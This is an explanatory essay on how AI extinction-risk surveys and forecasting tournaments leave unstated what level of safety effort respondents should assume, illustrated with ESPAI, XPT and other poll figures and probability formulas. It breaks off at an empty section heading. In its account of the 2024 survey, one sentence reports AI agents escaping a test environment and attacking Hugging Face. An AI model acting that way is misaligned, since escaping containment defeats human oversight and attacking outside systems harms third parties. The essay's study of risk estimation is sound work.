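# Unstated assumptions about safety effort in AI risk surveys and forecasting questions

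## What an AI risk question asks and what it leaves out

Estimates of how likely advanced AI is to destroy humanity come mostly from surveys and forecasting tournaments. The largest survey, according to its organisers, is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 researchers took part in the 2023 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reproduces the survey's main question on catastrophe, in which respondents estimate the probability that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer in 2023 was 5%.

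A machine-learning researcher answering carefully would consider how fast AI is moving and how hard it will be to control. She would also know that some of her colleagues work on making it safe, that governments have begun to write rules for it, and that some people want to slow it down. She could assume that these efforts will continue as they are, assume that they will grow, or leave them out and judge the technology alone. The question doesn't specify which. In the same survey, 70% of those asked thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it has now, so presumably most of them believe that more of it would do some good. But they don't necessarily expect society to give it that priority.

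The survey does state a background assumption in its question about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. HLMI is defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the question includes an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The extinction question includes no such instruction about safety. A probability question with no stated conditions is most plainly read as being about the world as it will actually turn out, including whatever safety work is done. Perhaps most respondents read the extinction question this way, but its text doesn't specify that they should.

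Many of the numbers people cite come from two other sources. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments. Participants gave probabilities and explained their reasons in writing. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives a median chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes, of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

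Metaculus is a public forecasting website where anyone with an account can enter a probability. The site combines these entries into a running community forecast, and each question resolves yes or no according to published criteria.

The ESPAI question doesn't specify a baseline, which is the level of safety effort and societal response assumed in a risk estimate. Safety effort is everything people do to reduce AI risk: technical research, company safeguards, regulation, and slowing or stopping development. An unconditional estimate is the probability of an outcome as events will actually unfold, including whatever safety effort people make. A conditional estimate is the probability of the outcome if a stated condition holds, for instance that nobody passes any new laws on AI.

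### "More than 10%"

In September 2026 an estimate of this kind made headlines. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned, warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), publicly agreed with him. In a post on X quoted by CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He did not say whether he had assumed that no such plan would ever be found or had already allowed for the chance that one would.

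Some journalists supplied a baseline themselves. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, summed up the claim as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", a phrase that is not in the post she reprints. The Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'*, attached the figure to a future in which researchers "fail to solve the problem of controlling" far more capable systems. Both articles treat Hubinger's estimate as conditional, though he may well have meant it to be unconditional.

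A 10% risk estimate means something substantially different depending on whether it assumes that researchers fail to solve the control problem in time. Suppose, for illustration, that they have an even chance of solving it in time and that the danger disappears if they do. A 10% risk if they fail is then a 5% risk overall, while a 10% overall risk implies a 20% risk if they fail.

The replies to Hubinger have the same gap. The L.A. Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, reported the view of optimists that most doomsday scenarios have not come true because "people, governments and corporations adjust and fix problems as they emerge". This is a strong objection if Hubinger's 10% leaves out such adjustment, but if the estimate already includes it, the dispute narrows to whether people will adjust better than Hubinger expects. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI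 pioneer, told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", while granting that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes the exchange, and no baseline comes up in it. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

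People in the field call a personal estimate like Hubinger's a "P(doom)", and there is no standard method for arriving at one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes each as a subjective judgement about several things, including how hard alignment is, how soon advanced AI will come and how capable governance will be. The figure therefore includes each person's view of governance, but a reader cannot work out that view from the figure alone.

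### Five baselines a respondent might adopt

**No further effort.** The respondent assumes that safety work stops today. Published findings and existing safeguards remain, but nobody adds to them or adapts them to newer systems. Hardly anyone expects this to happen, but a respondent might naturally assume it if they take the question to be about how dangerous the technology is in itself.

**Present effort frozen.** This baseline assumes that safety work continues at today's level. Researchers keep working, companies keep their current safeguards, existing laws stay in force, and nobody adds new measures. This is what "business as usual" usually means. It differs from the first baseline because a fixed number of researchers still makes discoveries. It also depends on the date at which effort is frozen. In the week of Hubinger's post, as the L.A. Times reported, California's governor signed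 one law that sets up a framework for independent bodies to assess AI systems and another that creates a registry of AI auditors. A respondent who froze effort just before the signing would have left out both laws.

**Present trends continue.** The respondent assumes that safety effort will keep growing at the rate it has been. She then has to decide which trend to follow, and different trends may point to different levels of effort. CBS News described a bill in the US House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would give Congress the authority to switch off AI models that threaten the public. It also described a letter in which more than 1,300 staff of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Someone who extrapolates from proposals and petitions will picture a much more active government than someone who extrapolates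 from enacted laws. Neither will picture a sudden break with the past, such as a treaty after a disaster.

**The effort actually expected.** The respondent guesses what people will do, allowing for bans, pauses and neglect. This baseline gives the unconditional estimate. It is the hardest of the five to apply, because she must forecast politics as well as technology. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack "expertise in non-technical factors that influence the trajectory of AI", which surely include the behaviour of legislatures.

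**Development free of outside intervention.** Under this baseline, companies do whatever safety work they choose, and no government or other outsider interferes. At least one survey states this assumption in its question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard University talk by Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Kestin and Soares used the ESPAI question and added an instruction in brackets: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." They acknowledge that the addition may have raised answers relative to ESPAI's, but the two surveys also took place more than two years apart and polled different groups, a self-selected audience and AI researchers. The instruction mostly rules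 out regulation, but respondents must still guess how much safety work companies will do voluntarily.

### One set of beliefs, several answers

Probability theory gives an exact relation between the unconditional estimate and the conditional ones, the law of total probability:

P(D) = Σₑ P(e) × P(D|e)

D is the disaster, here extinction or something as bad, and P(D) is its unconditional probability. Each e is one possible level of safety effort. P(e) is the probability that the world makes that level of effort, and P(D|e) is the probability of the disaster if it does. Σₑ means that P(e) × P(D|e) is added up over every level. The levels must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so that the P(e) add up to 100%.

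An invented example with only three levels shows how it works.

| Level of safety effort | Chance of this level | Risk at this level | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further effort | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Present effort | 50% | 12% | 6.0% |
| Large effort | 40% | 3% | 1.2% |
| All levels | 100% | | 10.2% |

Three people who hold exactly these beliefs could give different answers to the ESPAI question. The first assumes no further effort and answers 30%. The second assumes the present level of effort and answers 12%. The third takes the question to be about what will actually happen, weighs all three levels of effort by their likelihood, and answers 10.2%. Anyone who saw only these answers would conclude that the first person was about three times as worried as the third. The mean of the answers, 17.4%, doesn't estimate the risk under any of the three interpretations.

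People who disagree about the risk can also give the same answer, and so appear to agree in a table of survey results. Suppose a fourth hypothetical person believes the risk is 12% with no further safety effort, 5% with present effort and 1% with large effort. If this person assumes no further effort, they will answer 12%, the same as the second person, even though they think AI is less dangerous than the second person does at every level of effort.

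Discussion may not reveal such differences. Experts and superforecasters in the XPT argued for four months, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The paper suggests that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. Two people who answer from different baselines could also argue about the evidence for months without closing the gap, because the gap comes from their baselines. It would be a guess to say that this happened in the tournament.

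How much the baseline matters depends on what a respondent believes about safety effort. Someone convinced that nobody can control a superintelligent machine might put the risk at 95% on any baseline, and someone who thinks the danger is fanciful will answer close to zero on all of them. Answers vary most across baselines for people who think the danger is real and that safety work reduces it. In the invented example, the three answers are far apart because large effort cuts the risk to a tenth of what it would be with none.

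Respondents who try to give the unconditional estimate can still get it wrong by picturing only the most likely future and reporting the risk in it. In the example, that future is present effort, with a 12% risk, so they would give the same answer as if they had held effort fixed. That answer leaves out the 40% chance that people do much better and the 10% chance that they do worse. The error here is under two percentage points, but it would be larger if the less likely effort levels carried more extreme risks. If the risk under no further effort were 90% instead of 30%, the unconditional estimate would rise to 16.2%, while these respondents would still answer 12%.

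P(D|e) covers all the futures in which effort reaches level e, whatever the reason. Governments may make a large effort because AI has begun to go visibly wrong, in which case the futures with large effort start out more dangerous than average. The 3% would then overstate the risk that would remain if governments made the same effort without waiting for trouble. The formula still gives the right unconditional estimate, but the drop from 30% to 3% does not cleanly measure the effect of safety effort.

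The baseline also shifts between surveys that use the same wording. The median answer to the ESPAI extinction question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues describe the intervening year as one of broad progress in AI, during which governments in the US, the UK and the EU began to address its regulation. The median may have stayed the same because opinion had not changed, or equally because researchers saw both a more dangerous technology and a more serious response to it, and the two roughly cancelled out in their answers.

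## How the surveys of AI researchers word the question

For the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts emailed people who had published the year before at six leading machine-learning venues and offered them $50 to take part. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 15% of the people contacted replied. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, but that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were.

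To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. Nearly everyone (2,704 people) answered a question about the long-run effects of HLMI, and most also answered one of three differently worded questions about extinction.

### The long-run question assumes HLMI but no particular response

Respondents to the long-run question had to suppose that HLMI will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%, compared with a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for "extremely good".

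These estimates are conditional on HLMI eventually being developed, rather than on a level of safety effort. The condition does limit the safety effort respondents can assume in one respect, because stopping development is a form of safety effort and respondents who follow the instruction must set aside every future in which governments permanently prevent HLMI. Suppose a respondent sees a one in four chance of a permanent ban and thinks AI cannot cause extinction without HLMI. If she puts the risk of extinction at 8% assuming HLMI is developed, her unconditional estimate is 6%.

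The instruction leaves open everything short of a permanent ban. It is equally consistent with HLMI arriving after forty years of patient research under international inspection or next year from a company racing its competitors. The survey's definition of HLMI also included an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could arguably exist even if the law prohibited most uses of it.

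The mean for "extremely bad" had been 14% in 2022, so it fell by about a third in a year. Answers to the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both years show no such fall. This counts against the idea that respondents had become less afraid of the technology, or more confident that people would handle it well.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

The extinction question that people usually cite, called the general question here, gives "future AI advances" as the cause of the disaster. In 2023, 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another 661 answered a control question, which replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median was 10% and their mean was 19.4%. The remaining 655 answered a deadline question, which AI Impacts created in 2023 by adding "within the next 100 years" to the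 end of the general question. Their median was 5% and their mean was 14.4%. Grace and colleagues varied the wording partly to distinguish between scenarios and partly to see how much the wording affects answers. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

None of the three questions specifies what to assume about safety research, regulation or restraint. The general question names AI advances as the cause of the disaster, which may lead some respondents to judge the technology apart from any safety effort. But AI would also be the cause if it wiped out humanity despite thirty years of determined safety work, so the wording doesn't establish how much safety effort to assume.

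The control question comes closest to a statement about effort. We usually call someone unable to do something when they have tried and failed, or would fail if they tried. A respondent who reads "inability" this way will leave out disasters caused by neglect, such as a company switching off a working safeguard to save money, and disasters in which an AI system obeys a person who wants to do harm. On this reading, the control question covers only part of what the general question covers and should get lower answers, but the people who saw it gave higher ones.

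The word "inability" still doesn't specify how hard people tried. A respondent could take it to mean that people can't control advanced systems with the methods available in 2023, or that they still can't after decades of well-funded research. She could also take the question to be whether anyone could ever control such systems, however much work they did. That is closer to a question about computer science, and the baseline level of safety effort would hardly matter.

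The deadline limits both the time in which a disaster can happen and the time in which people can prepare for one. A respondent then has to estimate the safety effort of roughly the next four generations instead of, in principle, every future generation. This is more manageable but no better defined, because the question includes no more guidance about what those generations will do.

### Assumptions that the survey states elsewhere

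Other parts of the questionnaire did specify what respondents should assume about human behaviour. It asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI, defining a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year. Respondents were to "ignore the question of whether they would choose to". Another question asked what pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, with the instruction to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. Because of these instructions, respondents did not have to guess what companies would do. The extinction question could have included a similar instruction, either to ignore what governments might do or to include a best guess about it.

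Such instructions may affect forecasts a good deal. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got no such instruction were asked a very similar question about when every occupation could be automated, and they gave dates about 70 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they list several differences between the two questions that might explain the gap. One possibility is that respondents who weren't told to rule out a major disruption allowed for one.

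The survey also asked respondents to estimate how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of some input, such as funding or researcher effort. Researchers could similarly ask how much higher the risk would be if safety research were cut in half, but the survey's main results include no such question. Respondents may misread a condition even when it is stated, though. More people than the survey team expected answered 0% or 100% to the questions about halved inputs, which the team took as a possible sign of misunderstanding.

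Two other parts of the survey mention safety work, but not in connection with the probability of disaster. In one, respondents read a definition of AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. The examples included policy research and making machine-learning algorithms easier for humans to interpret. Of the 1,329 who answered, 70% wanted society to give such research a higher priority than it has now (34% chose "much more" and 36% chose "more"). Most of the rest chose "about the same", and 8% wanted less.

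The item on safety research uses the present level of effort as its reference point. Someone who had just answered it might well carry that level over to a question about extinction, but the item cannot have given respondents a shared baseline, wherever it stood in the questionnaire. The three extinction questions received 2,637 answers in total, so at least 1,308 people, about half, estimated the risk without answering it.

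The other set of questions concerned the alignment problem as the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it, in which a powerful system gives people what they asked for and not what they wanted. Of the respondents, 54% called this very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They were split on the value of working on it now. 31% thought this more valuable than working on other AI problems, and 30% thought it less valuable. A researcher who considers the problem important and hard but sees no special value in working on it today may expect other people to take it up later, when such systems are closer. If so, she presumably assumes growing effort when she estimates the risk.

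In 2023, 35% of respondents were most optimistic about humanity's future with slower AI progress, 27% with the current speed and 38% with faster progress. If respondents to an extinction question were told to assume that nobody slows AI down, those who favour a slowdown might raise their estimates. Those who favour speed might lower theirs if they think delay is dangerous, but they may simply want the benefits sooner, since the question about pace covered humanity's future in general. The median might hide most of the movement, because answers could shift in both directions.

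### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that invitations went to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people (10%) replied. The researchers removed people they had invited by mistake and analysed the answers of the remaining 1,580. The mean answer to the general question was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across all three extinction questions, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%. Of these people, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more. The general question, as Portfolio paraphrases it, still contains nothing about safety effort.

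The median on the general question doubled from 5% a year earlier, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so opinion may have moved less than the median suggests. When many people answer in round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of the respondents answer 10% or above. In 2023 the share who did so was already between 41% and 51%, so a fairly small shift could have been enough. The sample is another reason for caution, because the researchers think it probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which the survey recruits.

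The results were also more than 18 months old when they came out. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article that cites them, describes two events of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. The respondents gave their answers in December 2024, before either event. Those who gave an unconditional estimate had factored in the response to AI risk they expected at the time. They might now expect a stronger response, or think that the companies are less careful than they had supposed. A reader in late 2026 who treats the 10% as current is relying on a forecast of politics, as well as a judgement of the technology, that is two years old.

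People who quote the survey sometimes add a condition to its question. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as saying that the median view among the researchers is roughly a 10% chance that AI kills everyone "if we keep building it". The survey question doesn't include that condition, and it counts permanent disempowerment as well as death. Adding the condition may make the researchers sound less worried than they are. If they allowed for some chance that people will stop building advanced AI, and thought that stopping would make the world safer, their estimate for a world that keeps building it would be higher than 10%.

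### Other polls of researchers

Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in 2019, between the first two ESPAI rounds of 2016 and 2022, and published it in 2022. They reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of their data as not directly comparable. The definition matters especially for the long-run question, where respondents assume that HLMI exists and estimate its effects. Changing the definition changes the kind of machine they assume, and perhaps the date by which the world has to be ready for it, even if the rest of the question stays the same.

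News organisations have run smaller polls. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to end humanity before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reproduces the newspaper's definition, which covers extinction and any comparable, permanent loss of human control over the future. The definition specifies a date and an outcome but leaves out what people do in the meantime. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%. Other respondents called it low, and a third group thought too little is known to make an estimate. Some in the third group may have meant that too little is known about the technology, and others that too little is known about the politics.

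In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Thirty percent found a major threat within five years very credible if AI becomes able to improve itself. Like the ESPAI instruction to suppose that HLMI exists, this condition specifies what AI can do. More than half of the researchers wanted development of the most powerful models slowed or suspended, but Alliancy mentions no assumption about whether that will happen when it reports the catastrophe figure.

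Among these surveys, only the Harvard audience poll asked a question that ruled out most outside intervention. Kestin and Soares report a median answer in the 40–60% range and a mean of 50.5%, far above the median of 5% and mean of 16.2% for ESPAI's general question. The two surveys also differed in date, audience and answer format, with Harvard respondents picking from ranges and ESPAI respondents typing a number, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the added instruction. Measuring its effect would require giving it to a random half of a single audience.

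### Surveys of people who work on safety

Estimates from safety researchers are also hard to interpret because the baseline includes their own future work. For example, SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and that he would leave his job if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the risk. His estimate should then be higher for a world in which he and his colleagues stopped work, but readers can't tell from the published number how much higher.

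In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, included this kind of effort in the wording of a survey question. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several research institutes and funders, and 44 replied. Both questions asked for the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. This category is wider than extinction, so one would expect higher numbers than ESPAI's. When the stated cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. When it was AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

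Bensinger explained in a note what he meant by "enough." He asked respondents to compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that puts a huge effort into technical safety. For example, ten thousand top researchers, running as digital copies of human brains, might work on the problem for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone builds human-level AI.

So the note fixes the effort in the comparison world, but each respondent still has to guess the effort in ours. Let A be the event that the future goes badly wrong as things will actually unfold, and B the event that it goes wrong even with the huge effort. The research question is then about the cases in which A happens and B would not have happened. If extra research never causes a disaster that would otherwise have been avoided, the probability of those cases is

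P(A and not B) = P(A) − P(B)

The answer should be the difference between the risk as things stand and the risk with the huge effort. Someone who puts these at 25% and 5% should answer 20%, and so should a far more pessimistic person who puts them at 90% and 70%. A low answer may therefore mean that someone sees little danger, or that they see a great deal and doubt that technical research would remove it.

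At least one respondent seems to have been in the second position. This person answered 90% to the intent question but 20% to the research question, which was the median, so they would have looked typical from the research question alone. They commented that technical research is necessary but that the world needs a major effort on a much broader range of things.

Other respondents, who all had the note in front of them, explained that they had read the safety effort in the question in different ways. One argued that a civilisation prepared to do 200 years of research first must also be prepared to pause everything else, and that this willingness alone would remove most of the risk. Another thought that a world with so much technical work would probably put far more into governance and ethics as well, and was unsure how to allow for that. A third wrote that the answer depended heavily on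 whether the ten thousand researchers build the AI themselves or hand a blueprint to other people, who might not follow it. A fourth, who answered 50%, pictured an effort "much better" than ours but not ideal.

The respondents were commenting on an extreme and rather strange comparison, so their comments don't show that defining the effort is hopeless. An instruction to assume that current laws stay in force might cause fewer problems. The sample also limits what one can conclude from the medians. On the intent question, respondents who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80%, while those who named any other employer averaged 28%. Bensinger warned that knowing his views may have influenced some people.

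A separate survey of AI risk researchers from about the same time had 75 respondents, partly from the same organisations. It defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The median estimate of its probability was 10% and the mean 23%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. The definition depends on human conduct, but respondents still have to decide what that conduct will be.

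Another question in the same survey did specify a level of effort. Respondents imagined a world like ours, except that AI safety and governance get no further money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationalism, three overlapping movements with many members in the field. This is a limited version of the "no further effort" baseline, since companies, governments and other researchers continue their work. The same respondents also estimated the risk without this condition, so subtracting one answer from the other shows how much each respondent thinks this community's further efforts change the risk. None of the ESPAI questions allows this comparison.

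In a February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders, the median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Each falls between the corresponding figures for Bensinger's two questions, but the groups were polled nearly five years apart, so the resemblance could easily be chance.

The table lists the surveys whose wording can be compared. The fourth column describes any wording about human effort that does not specify how much there will be.

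| Survey | Year | Wording | Baseline stated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, long-run question | 2023 | Overall impact of HLMI on humanity in the long run | No, only that HLMI will exist | "Extremely bad": median 5%, mean 9% |
| ESPAI, general question | 2023 | "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| ESPAI, control question | 2023 | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction", or similar disempowerment | No, but "inability" suggests an attempt | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
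| ESPAI, deadline question | 2023 | General question plus "within the next 100 years" | No | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| ESPAI, general question | 2024 | Future AI progress causing extinction or similarly lasting, severe disempowerment (paraphrase) | No | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Bensinger, research question | 2021 | Future drastically worse through "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" | Only for the comparison world | Median 20%, mean about 30% |
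| Bensinger, intent question | 2021 | Future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | No | Median 30%, mean about 40% |
| Survey of 75 AI risk researchers | 2021 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | No, but a separate question removes one community's work | Median 10%, mean 23% |
| Harvard audience | Published 2026 | ESPAI general question, with companies "largely unimpeded by external intervention" | Partly: outside intervention, but not companies' own safety work | Median in the 40–60% range, mean 50.5% |

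## How forecasting tournaments and Metaculus word the question

A forecasting question has published resolution criteria, and the organisers score each forecaster against the outcome once they know it, whereas nobody will ever score answers to the ESPAI extinction question.

Scoring affects the baseline forecasters use even when a question's wording leaves out safety effort, as ESPAI's does. In spring 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a median of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. A panellist might think the chance would be 80% if nobody tightened today's safeguards, but expect new rules to bring it down to 60%. If she answers 80% and the rules come in and work, she'll score worse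 than if she had answered 60%, even if she meant her answer to describe a world without the rules. Scoring therefore favours the unconditional estimate, which requires her to forecast the rules as well as the technology.

### Scoring a forecast of extinction

One common method of scoring, the Brier score, gives each forecaster a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p and answers q expects a penalty of

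p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Her expected penalty is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by saying what she believes. But if the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to apply the penalty in the first term. That leaves (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q is zero. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore answer zero even if she thought extinction very likely.

The distortion is smaller for a catastrophe that kills only part of humanity. Let s be the chance that, after such a catastrophe, the forecaster is alive and somebody still keeps the scores. Her best answer is then

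q = ps / (ps + 1 − p)

If she believes the risk is 10% and gives herself an even chance of being around to collect, she should answer about 5.3%.

Some users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, have noticed the problem. One user, commenting on *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?*, suspected that the prices for nuclear and AI disasters were too low because such a disaster would quite likely kill the person betting on it, so there was "no profit advantage to betting them yes". Another user, commenting on *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, observed that most questions have "an implicit conditional on Manifold existing".

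Distant dates weaken the incentive further. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) opened in August 2024 and should resolve in July 2100. A forecaster who was 30 when it opened would by then be about 106. She also gets no feedback along the way, so if she wrongly assumes safety effort will stay at its present level, she may never learn of the mistake, as she soon would on a question about next year. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, named two reasons, among others, why ordinary tournaments suit existential risk poorly. Feedback is slow, and there are few good proxies, meaning nearer events that would show who is right about the distant ones.

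The criteria for a question about 2100 still imply an unconditional estimate, but forecasters have little to gain by giving one. Superforecasters may do so out of habit, because they earned their reputation on short-range questions where they had to allow for policy changes. Experts without that training may be more inclined to judge the technology alone. This could account for some of the gap between the two groups in the XPT, but it is only a guess.

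### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT required far more work from its 169 participants than a survey does, and it had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the later stages, experts and superforecasters debated each other and revised their forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

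For the question on AI extinction, forecasters estimated how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A companion question covered catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Each question specifies a cause, a threshold and three dates, but not what forecasters should assume about policy or safety research.

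For catastrophe by 2100, the median was 2.13% among superforecasters and several times higher among the AI experts. For extinction by 2100, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among the experts. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050. Medians don't subtract exactly, but more than nine-tenths of the extinction risk they saw this century appears to fall after 2050. In 2022, nobody could know much about the AI laws of the 2060s, so the superforecasters' estimate depends mainly on safety effort in the decades they knew least about.

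Participants could not change their forecasts after 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They therefore formed any expectations about the response to AI before the technology had become a regular subject of legislation.

#### Rewarding answers that nobody can check in time

Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, they used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others most accurately got the best scores. The organisers also gave prizes for good explanations of forecasts, and the explanations included arguments on both sides about regulation.

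Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to study how others think, but it doesn't favour the unconditional estimate as ordinary scoring does. Suppose a participant believes that most superforecasters will assume safety effort stays at its present level and answer 2%, while she thinks the unconditional figure is 1%. She earns most by predicting 2% for them. She can still give 1% as her own forecast, but no reward depends on it. If the others mostly gave unconditional estimates, she would do best to predict those.

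This affects how reliable the scores are as evidence. Participants who predicted others well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The fifth of superforecasters with the best scores gave a median estimate of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, which is some reason to trust the lower figure. But superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. If they share a way of reading such questions, anyone who knows it will score well, whether or not it leads to the right answer.

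Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the original hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce agreed estimates. The format may have left too little time to find out why people disagreed. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, recalled that the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions each and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. A group that hurried through 15 questions could easily have missed differences in its members' assumptions about policy.

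Forecasters also differed in how much care they took. One participant complained that some gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* counts between five and ten forecasts of exactly zero on each of four extinction questions, including the one on AI, and most came from superforecasters. By the law of total probability, an unconditional estimate of zero requires zero risk at every level of safety effort that has any chance of occurring. Someone who believes that doesn't need a baseline for safety effort, but it's a very strong claim, and some of the zeros may be small numbers that people rounded down.

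#### Two conditions added afterwards

The tournament had no conditional questions about extinction caused by AI, but a follow-up questionnaire did. Participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully) had arisen by 2070. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1%. The same people had given 0.225% in the tournament, so the condition seems to have more than quadrupled their estimate. Only about two dozen experts replied, and their median rose from 2% to 6%.

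The follow-up question was about the probability of human extinction, without specifying AI as the cause. In the tournament, superforecasters as a whole gave a median of 1% for extinction from all causes, the same as their answer here, so some of the apparent rise may come from counting nuclear war and pandemics. Either way, the condition specifies what AI can do, as ESPAI's long-run question does, but forecasters still have to guess how the world will respond.

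The same questionnaire did state a level of effort elsewhere. It asked participants to imagine that no government, organisation or individual was currently spending anything to avoid catastrophes, and then to divide $50 billion among the various risks. This baseline is more extreme than "no further effort" because it removes existing work as well as future additions. Superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. When they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, in the world as it is, they gave AI the most. They may have thought that existing work already covers nuclear risk better than AI risk. Participants could evidently work with a stated baseline, but the organisers used this one only to ask about spending, and nobody estimated the probability of extinction under it.

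### The 2026 expert panel

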